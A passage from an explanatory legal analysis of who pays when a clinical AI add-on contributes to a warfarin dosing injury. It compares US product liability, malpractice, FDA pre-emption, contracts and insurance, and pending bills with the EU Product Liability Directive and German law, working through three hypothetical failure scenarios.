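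The vendor is harder to hold liable. It would argue that a general model is not defective just because it reads medication lists less well than its predecessor, and that the danger came from using it for dosing. If it supplied the model on standard terms, it also did not participate in the integration. Negligence may be a better claim. In *Garcia*, the judge found a duty because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Here, only the vendor controlled the timing of the update. But the vendor could answer that it had offered a fixed version and the developer chose not to use it. The patient's case would be much stronger if the vendor offered no fixed version, or changed one that it had promised to keep stable.

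The malpractice claim does not depend on the update, because the interaction between warfarin and this antibiotic is well known and a competent doctor should recognise it. ArentFox Schiff warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments face negligence claims. A jury would probably divide responsibility between the doctor and the developer, and make the vendor pay only if the evidence about its conduct was unusually bad.

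### The add-on retrieved an outdated guideline

In the second version, the model read the notes correctly and searched for advice on the antibiotic. It found an old protocol that recommended no change in dose, although the developer's library also contained the current one.

The developer might argue that the protocol was an idea, not a product, as in the mushroom case. The patient should therefore sue over the software around it, which did not remove superseded documents or rank newer ones first. Both fixes are inexpensive, which helps prove a design defect. The failure to make them also supports a negligence claim, since anyone who maintains a medical library can foresee that guidelines will change.

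The vendor has a good defence because its model's output accurately reflected the passage the model received. Under the component parts rule, the supplier of a sound component is not liable merely because someone else built a defective product with it.

The failure-to-warn claim depends on whether the doctor could easily see the protocol's date. If the recommendation displayed it prominently, the developer could argue that it had warned the professional best placed to notice if the protocol was out of date. That defence would be much weaker if the recommendation displayed only a title. The doctor might be liable for malpractice either way, because the professional standard is current practice, not what the software retrieved.

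If the clinic had uploaded the old protocol itself, most of the negligence would probably shift to the clinic, though the patient could still ask why the developer's software accepted a medical document without an expiry date.

### The clinic switched off an alert

In the third version, the model again missed the antibiotic, but the add-on had a separate alert based on a fixed table of drug interactions. The clinic had switched off the alert because staff complained about too many warnings.

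The clinic is now the main target for a lawsuit. Because it removed a safeguard, the patient could claim that it was negligent in managing its software as well as responsible for its doctor's malpractice. If the clinic never told the doctor that the alert was off, the doctor may reasonably have taken the absence of an alert to mean that there was no interaction. That would give the doctor a partial defence but weaken the clinic's position.

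The developer would argue that the clinic had altered a safe product. Courts often accept this defence, but it is weaker when the alteration was foreseeable, as it may be here because clinicians often tire of frequent alerts. The patient could argue that the add-on should not have let anyone switch off the most serious warnings, or should at least have displayed a notice that they were off.

The learned intermediary rule fits poorly if the developer's manual clearly explained the danger but only the clinic's IT manager read it. The rule assumes that a trained professional receives the warning and uses it when treating the patient. The developer could still argue that it had properly warned its customer, but a notice on the doctor's screen would have been a much better defence.

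As before, the vendor would pay only if the patient could show that the model itself was defective, because the vendor had no part in the decision about the alert.

### How FDA status affects the lawsuit

Federal device law can block, or "pre-empt", some of these claims. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury verdict against a manufacturer can count as a state requirement, because it means the manufacturer should have designed the device or written its warnings differently.

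In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. FDA had granted the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's state claims. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law gives a remedy for the same failure.

The Court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), about a pacemaker part with 510(k) clearance. FDA had checked the part mainly for equivalence and had not imposed specific design requirements that could displace state law. For the warfarin add-on, the main possibilities are:

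| FDA status of the add-on | Can the patient bring state design and warning claims? |
| --- | --- |
| Premarket approval | Mostly not, unless the developer broke a federal requirement |
| De Novo classification | Often, but detailed federal controls may bar some claims |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly yes |
| Not a device, or a device under enforcement discretion | Yes |

UpDoc's clearance would therefore give it little protection if a patient received a wrong insulin dose. The app is sparsely regulated, so there is even less federal law to displace a state claim.

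Premarket approval might not protect a developer after an unannounced model update either. FDA would have approved a particular product, and the patient could argue that the developer broke federal law by selling a different one. This would be a strong reason to use a fixed version of the model, but few developers will face this question because they will avoid premarket approval if they can.

A developer whose add-on is not a device has no pre-emption defence, but it can argue to a jury that the doctor should have reviewed the add-on's recommendation. The exclusion for decision support depends on the doctor being able to review each one. Doctors may not realise that a tool's exemption from FDA review strengthens its maker's argument against them.

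Pre-emption does not protect doctors or clinics from malpractice claims. If patients cannot sue the manufacturer of an approved device, they have more reason to sue the doctor.

### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

A contract between the developer and the vendor cannot take away the patient's right to sue, because the patient did not sign it. It determines how the companies divide the cost of a claim. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Google's terms for MedGemma require the developer to cover Google's losses.

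Suppose a California jury values the warfarin patient's losses at $1 million: $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $600,000 for pain and suffering. The jury finds the developer 60% responsible and the clinic 40%. The developer owes $600,000. If the developer paid the vendor $40,000 in fees last year, it can usually recover at most $40,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor broke a promise to give notice of updates.

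The developer may also have agreed to indemnify the clinic, meaning to cover what the clinic has to pay. Under a broad indemnity, the developer would also pay the clinic's $400,000. Developers usually try to exclude the customer's own negligence, which would matter most if the clinic had switched off the alert.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the company that gave it. If the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, California law makes the clinic pay all of the economic losses but only its own share of the pain and suffering:

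$400,000 + 40% × $600,000 = $640,000

The clinic pays $240,000 more than its original share, and the patient loses the other $360,000. A clinic choosing between two add-ons should therefore ask for proof of insurance as well as accuracy figures.

That insurance may not cover the accident. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. A doctor's malpractice policy may cover careless treatment but not a claim that the clinic's own software was defective. ArentFox Schiff advises health organisations to check their professional, general and technology policies, and to negotiate indemnities from vendors for cases where the software invents information or fails to recognise an emergency. A large hospital might obtain such an indemnity, but a small practice will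 probably have to choose among products sold on standard terms.

### California's AB 316 and two federal bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the warfarin case, the law covers the vendor, the developer and the clinic.

AB 316 prevents a developer from arguing that the model made the decision by itself. Defendants can still dispute causation, blame each other, or argue that nobody could have predicted the particular error. This last argument is close to the barred one, so courts will have to distinguish them. The law also does not make a chatbot a product or create a new right to sue. Its main value is to block a defence that would otherwise leave the patient with nobody to hold responsible.

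Two bills in Congress would go much further, in opposite directions. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and allow claims against developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer, such as a clinic, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could affect liability caps based on twelve months of fees.

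Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish and update information about how the system works and where it fails. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

In the warfarin case, the patient would no longer have to argue under AI LEAD that the add-on was a product, and switching off the alert might count as a substantial modification by the clinic. Under RISE, a developer that had published the required information might pay nothing, and the doctor would bear much more of the cost. RISE would not protect the maker of an app that advises patients directly.

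Neither bill appears to have left committee. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Who should bear the loss?

Vaidya reported that provider groups asked FDA in October to hold technology companies responsible. The accident in which the vendor changed the model supports their position, because the doctor could not have tested the new version or even known that it existed.

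The American Medical Association took a more moderate position at the end of that month, when it published a framework on who should be responsible for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The association argues that physicians, developers and health care organisations have distinct responsibilities, and that each should be accountable for its own (Vaidya, 2026, describes the accompanying brief in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This division is more useful than making developers responsible for everything, because a developer cannot stop a clinic from ignoring its instructions.

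Developers can reply that the doctor sees the patient and makes the final decision, a view reflected in the RISE Act. In the industry's letter to FDA, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes related points about regulation, though not about lawsuits. It wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules and warns that a poorly calibrated framework could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. A small developer facing a $600,000 judgment, with $40,000 to recover from its vendor, might well leave the market.

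The reply is convincing only where the doctor has a realistic chance of catching the mistake. A doctor should notice that a common antibiotic interacts with warfarin, but can't be expected to notice a slight error in a dose calculated from twelve variables. Companies also sell these tools on the promise that they save time, and a doctor who repeats every calculation saves none. A developer that advertises fewer minutes per patient should not escape liability by assuming that the doctor will spend those minutes checking its work.

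## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software among the products it covers, so in Europe the warfarin patient's lawyer would not have to argue that an add-on is a product. If a defective product injures someone, its manufacturer has to pay even if it took reasonable care. The Directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software on its own was a product.

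### Which products and which countries

The new rules apply to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but the 1985 rules cover only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

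Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules. Prof. Valmed, the German product for doctors, has been on sale since 2025, and replacing its base model next year might count as such a change. EU product law usually treats each item separately, so a machine sold in 2027 is a new product even if its design is old. A hosted program has no separate items, so it is also unclear whether a clinic that subscribes in 2027 is getting an old product or a new one. Developers would be wise to assume the new rules apply.

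A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Other countries may have finished during the autumn.

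Until a country passes a law implementing the Directive, a patient generally cannot rely on the Directive itself to sue a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The law of the patient's home country normally applies if the product was on sale there, so a German developer could face the new rules at home and the old ones in Spain.

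### The developer, the vendor and the clinic as manufacturers

The add-on developer is the manufacturer of the finished product, whether it supplies the software as a download or as a hosted service. The base model is a component, which under the Directive can be intangible and can include a digital service that the product needs to work. If a defective component makes the product defective, the component's manufacturer is also liable. In *Garcia*, Google's liability as a component supplier depended partly on how closely it had worked with Character Technologies. A European patient would have to show only that the model was defective and made the add-on defective, without having to show any such involvement by the model vendor.

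The vendor has a defence if the defect comes from the add-on's design or from the developer's instructions to the vendor. For example, OpenAI could use this defence if a developer told GPT to ignore a patient's other medicines. If the vendor is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

A clinic that builds its own add-on can be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Using someone else's add-on does not make a clinic a manufacturer. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in 2001, when it treated a Danish hospital as the producer of a defective fluid that it had made but never sold. The hospital had used the fluid to flush a donated kidney, which became unusable. A Portuguese clinic group that copied Penda's AI Consult might not need a CE mark because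 of the in-house exemption, but it would still be liable without fault if the tool was defective. American courts seldom apply strict liability to clinics.

Free and open-source software is outside the Directive if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) says that putting such software in an open repository does not normally count as commercial, but supplying it for money does. So does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the maker uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for the software's defects.

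MedGemma probably does not qualify for the directive's open-source exemption, because Google restricts how it can be used. These restrictions are just as much of an obstacle under the AI Act's open-source exemption. Google could also find it hard to show that it releases medical models outside its business. If a court did exempt MedGemma, a developer who fine-tuned it would be liable for the original model's faults and could not share that liability with Google.

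### Control over updates

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive keeps that defence, but not for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of updates needed for safety, when these are within the manufacturer's control.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates, and it also controls another company's update if it authorised or consented to it. A developer who calls a model by a name that the vendor can reassign to a different version has arguably consented to every version the vendor supplies. If so, the developer could not defend itself by showing that its product was safe until the vendor changed the model.

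Staying on a fixed version of the model avoids this problem but creates a smaller one. If the developer learns that the old model misses a dangerous interaction and does not switch to an available safer version, that could count as failing to provide a necessary update. The patient would still have to show that the old model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, because the existence of a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

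Someone else becomes the manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available or put it into service. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law, such as the AI Act's test for high-risk systems once that applies. If safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

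- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

If a hospital IT company rewrote an add-on's standing instructions to make it recommend doses it used to refuse, and then supplied it to other hospitals, the company would probably be liable as a manufacturer unless it proved that the harm came from a part it had not changed.

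Whether an update counts as a "substantial modification" matters less to the original developer than it does in device law, because the developer is liable for its own harmful updates either way. The label matters more for old products and old claims, because a patient normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, and a substantial modification restarts that period. A developer that replaces its base model every two years might therefore never reach the end of the ten years.

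### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large may reasonably expect or than the law requires. A particular patient's expectations do not set the standard. Courts must consider all the circumstances, several of which matter for add-ons.

A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer whose add-on regularly recommends dangerous doses cannot escape liability by telling doctors to check every answer. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a machine operator who stops concentrating. A doctor who has approved dozens of recommendations that day and approves the next one without reading it is a fairly close parallel.

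Courts must also consider how a product may change as it learns. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm or a drug interaction alert is, its failure to do so counts towards finding it defective.

Another rule could greatly help patients suing over language models. It lets a court find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The rule began with pacemakers, because testing each one would have required surgery. Every user of a fixed model version gets the same weights, so a patient could argue that one proven failure to recognise an antibiotic is evidence about every copy of that version. The developer would answer that a language model fails on some wordings and not others,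 and that another product may give it different instructions. The patient's argument is most convincing when the proven failure involved the same add-on in the same configuration.

The main difficulty is that the preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer might argue that a wrong warfarin dose is the same kind of bad advice.

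The newspaper comparison does not seem to work for a dose that the software generates for one patient. Under the preamble, AI systems are software, and software can cause damage through its execution. The dose exists only because the program ran. The newspaper is more like a publisher whose guideline contains a misprint that an add-on quotes accurately.

### Evidence and presumptions

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has two kinds of help. First, once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents, and can require the defendant to explain technical evidence in an understandable form. For an add-on, the evidence might be the test results, the instructions,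 the retrieved passages and a record of which model version was running.

This is a larger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties to a lawsuit already exchange documents extensively. Reed Smith reports that Belgium's government accepts that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. National versions will differ. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's does not require new material (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

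The duty to disclose evidence applies only to the parties in the case, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the developer may therefore not get the vendor's records of what changed in an update, which is a good reason to sue both.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
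| --- | --- |
| The defendant did not disclose the evidence it had to | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

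The second row connects liability to device law. If the developer sold a warfarin dosing add-on in the EU without a CE mark, the patient could argue that this broke a safety rule. The developer might reply that the missing mark was a procedural breach that harmed nobody. The patient would have better evidence if the developer had failed to test the software against common drug interactions, because device law requires manufacturers to control foreseeable risks. Missing logs can also be evidence where the law requires a product to be able to keep them.

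Compliance with safety rules does not protect a European manufacturer the way premarket approval can protect an American one. A certificate is useful evidence of safety, and a manufacturer without one is in a weaker position, but a certified product can still be defective. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

The rule in the last row of the table was written with AI in mind. A patient who claims that proof is excessively difficult only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes causation hard to show. This lowers the burden considerably in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact almost beyond doubt. The same rule would help an American patient less, because American civil courts only require a fact to be more likely than not. Finland and Sweden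 have proposed wording that may make the presumption even easier to obtain, but Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive permits that.

A developer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Germany keeps this defence, but Finland's draft omits it. The defence would rarely help with a language model, because researchers have known for years that such models leave out facts and invent others, even if nobody predicted the particular sentence that the model misread.

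### The warfarin accident under European rules

Suppose the same accident happens in Germany in 2027, with a certified add-on new enough for the Directive to apply. The add-on fails to account for a new antibiotic's effect on warfarin, the doctor approves the unchanged dose, and the patient bleeds.

| Version | Likely result in the United States | Likely result under the Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
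| The vendor changed the model | The doctor and developer share the loss | The developer owes all of it, and the vendor may too |
| The add-on retrieved an old guideline | The developer pays if its design was faulty or careless, perhaps with the doctor | The developer owes all of it |
| The clinic switched off an alert | The clinic pays most | The developer may owe all of it, and can then pursue the clinic |

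If the vendor changed the model, the developer has almost no defence, even if it was not careless. A dosing tool that overlooks a common antibiotic is less safe than people are entitled to expect, too much warfarin typically causes bleeding, and the developer consented to the update.

The vendor is in a weaker position in Europe than in America, though it can still argue that the defect lay in the add-on's design and not in the general model. That argument is strong if the vendor offered a fixed version, but much weaker if it advertised the model for use with patient records.

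In the second version, the developer might argue that the old guideline was information. The patient could respond with an example from the preamble, which treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a related service and therefore as a component. A library of current guidelines does much the same for a retrieval add-on. As in America, the patient could also sue over the search software, and the vendor should not have to pay.

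The third version differs most from the American result. An act by someone other than the patient does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, so the clinic's decision to switch off the alert would not reduce what the developer owes if the product was defective. The two sides would therefore argue, much as in America, about whether a product is safe if a clinic can switch off such an alert. The patient's argument seems stronger if the switch was an ordinary setting. The developer might escape liability if the clinic had altered the code against the developer's instructions.

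The Directive also has no equivalent of the American learned intermediary rule. A European court would consider the manual and the user's training when deciding what safety people may expect, but the doctor's negligence would not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

### Dividing the bill

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the patient loses €100,000, and a court would assign 60% of the responsibility to the developer and 40% to the clinic. The patient can collect all €100,000 from the developer, which then has to recover €40,000 from the clinic under national law. If the developer is bankrupt, a negligent clinic in Germany will generally still owe the patient the full amount. The Californian patient in the earlier example lost $360,000 when the developer went bankrupt, but the German patient is fully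 compensated as long as one liable party can pay. EU device law also requires manufacturers to have financial cover in proportion to their size and the device's risk.

The claimant will often be an insurer. The Directive allows claims by anyone who takes over the injured person's rights, and in Germany a statutory health insurer that pays for treatment automatically takes over the patient's claim for that cost. About nine in ten Germans have such insurance. An insurer that sees the same add-on in several patients' files has far more reason to investigate it than a single patient does.

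No contract or national law can limit what the manufacturer owes the patient. Capping a vendor's liability at twelve months' fees therefore does not protect the vendor from a patient's claim, but the cap may still limit what the developer can recover from the vendor afterwards. National law decides whether it does. German courts are strict about liability caps in standard terms, even between businesses, but a developer whose contract is governed by Californian law could not count on the same strictness.

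To help small software companies, the directive lets a company that builds someone else's software into its product agree not to seek repayment from the supplier if that software proves defective. The agreement does not affect the patient's rights, and it is allowed only if the supplier is a small enterprise, which broadly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

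The rule helps a small add-on developer when its add-on goes into a larger product, but does little when the developer buys from a large vendor, because the vendor is then the supplier. Prof. Valmed offers an interface for other health care programs, so its manufacturer, if still small enough, could ask the makers of those programs for such a promise. The promise would need to be in the contract before an accident.

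Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and that Germany's government considered it unnecessary because companies can already agree to such terms. That is a fair point, but large vendors can then ask for the same promise. The Directive does not expressly forbid this, and they have more power to insist on it.

### The clinic's liability in Germany

The Directive applies to products and not to services as such, so a clinic that uses an add-on it did not make is normally liable under national law. The Court of Justice made this distinction in 2011, after a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery in Besançon. The hospital had used the mattress but not made it, so the 1985 directive did not cover its liability. France could therefore keep its rule that public hospitals pay for injuries from defective equipment even when they are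 not at fault.

A clinic's liability can change if it supplies the software, such as a warfarin app, to patients, because it may then be a distributor. As a distributor, it would be liable only if no responsible company in the EU could be identified and the clinic failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

Germany mostly requires fault. Under its Civil Code, doctors must meet the generally accepted professional standard at the time of treatment, and the patient must prove that the doctor fell short of it and that this caused the harm. The Code eases this burden in some situations. If the doctor made a gross error, meaning one that a competent doctor should never make, the court presumes that it caused the patient's injury if it could cause that kind of injury. If the records do not mention a necessary step, the court presumes that nobody took it. If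 the harm came from a risk that the clinic could fully control, such as faulty equipment, the court presumes an error.

Overlooking this antibiotic might well be a gross error, because the interaction is well known. The clinic would then be liable in all three versions of the accident. In the third version, the patient could also argue that the clinic fully controlled the alert settings. But if the add-on had made a small mistake in a complicated calculation, a doctor who reasonably relied on it might not be at fault, and the patient would have to claim compensation from the developer or vendor.

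### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

The proposal would have let national law define fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If a patient showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused it.

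Opponents thought the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the new product rules, and that legislators should first see how those worked. Industry groups also objected to another set of rules. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, argued that withdrawing it would leave companies with 27 national systems and benefit the largest technology firms. Consumer groups wanted to keep the proposal because product liability does not apply to everyone who uses AI carelessly.

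The new Directive already lets patients seek disclosure of evidence from developers and vendors, who usually hold the technical evidence, and rely on presumptions against them. Patients can do neither against a clinic that only uses the software. The Directive also doesn't compensate patients for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone, such as when an add-on gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect but injures nobody.

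However, the withdrawn proposal would not have helped the warfarin patient much. Its preamble excluded cases where AI only gave advice and a person made the harmful decision, on the grounds that the patient could trace the harm to that person. A doctor approved the warfarin dose, so the patient's claim against the clinic would have remained an ordinary negligence case. The withdrawal matters more to a patient who gets advice directly from a clinic's chatbot. If the clinic has set up the chatbot badly, that patient has to prove under national law how a careless setting led to a particular answer, and in many countries has only a limited right to see the clinic's logs.
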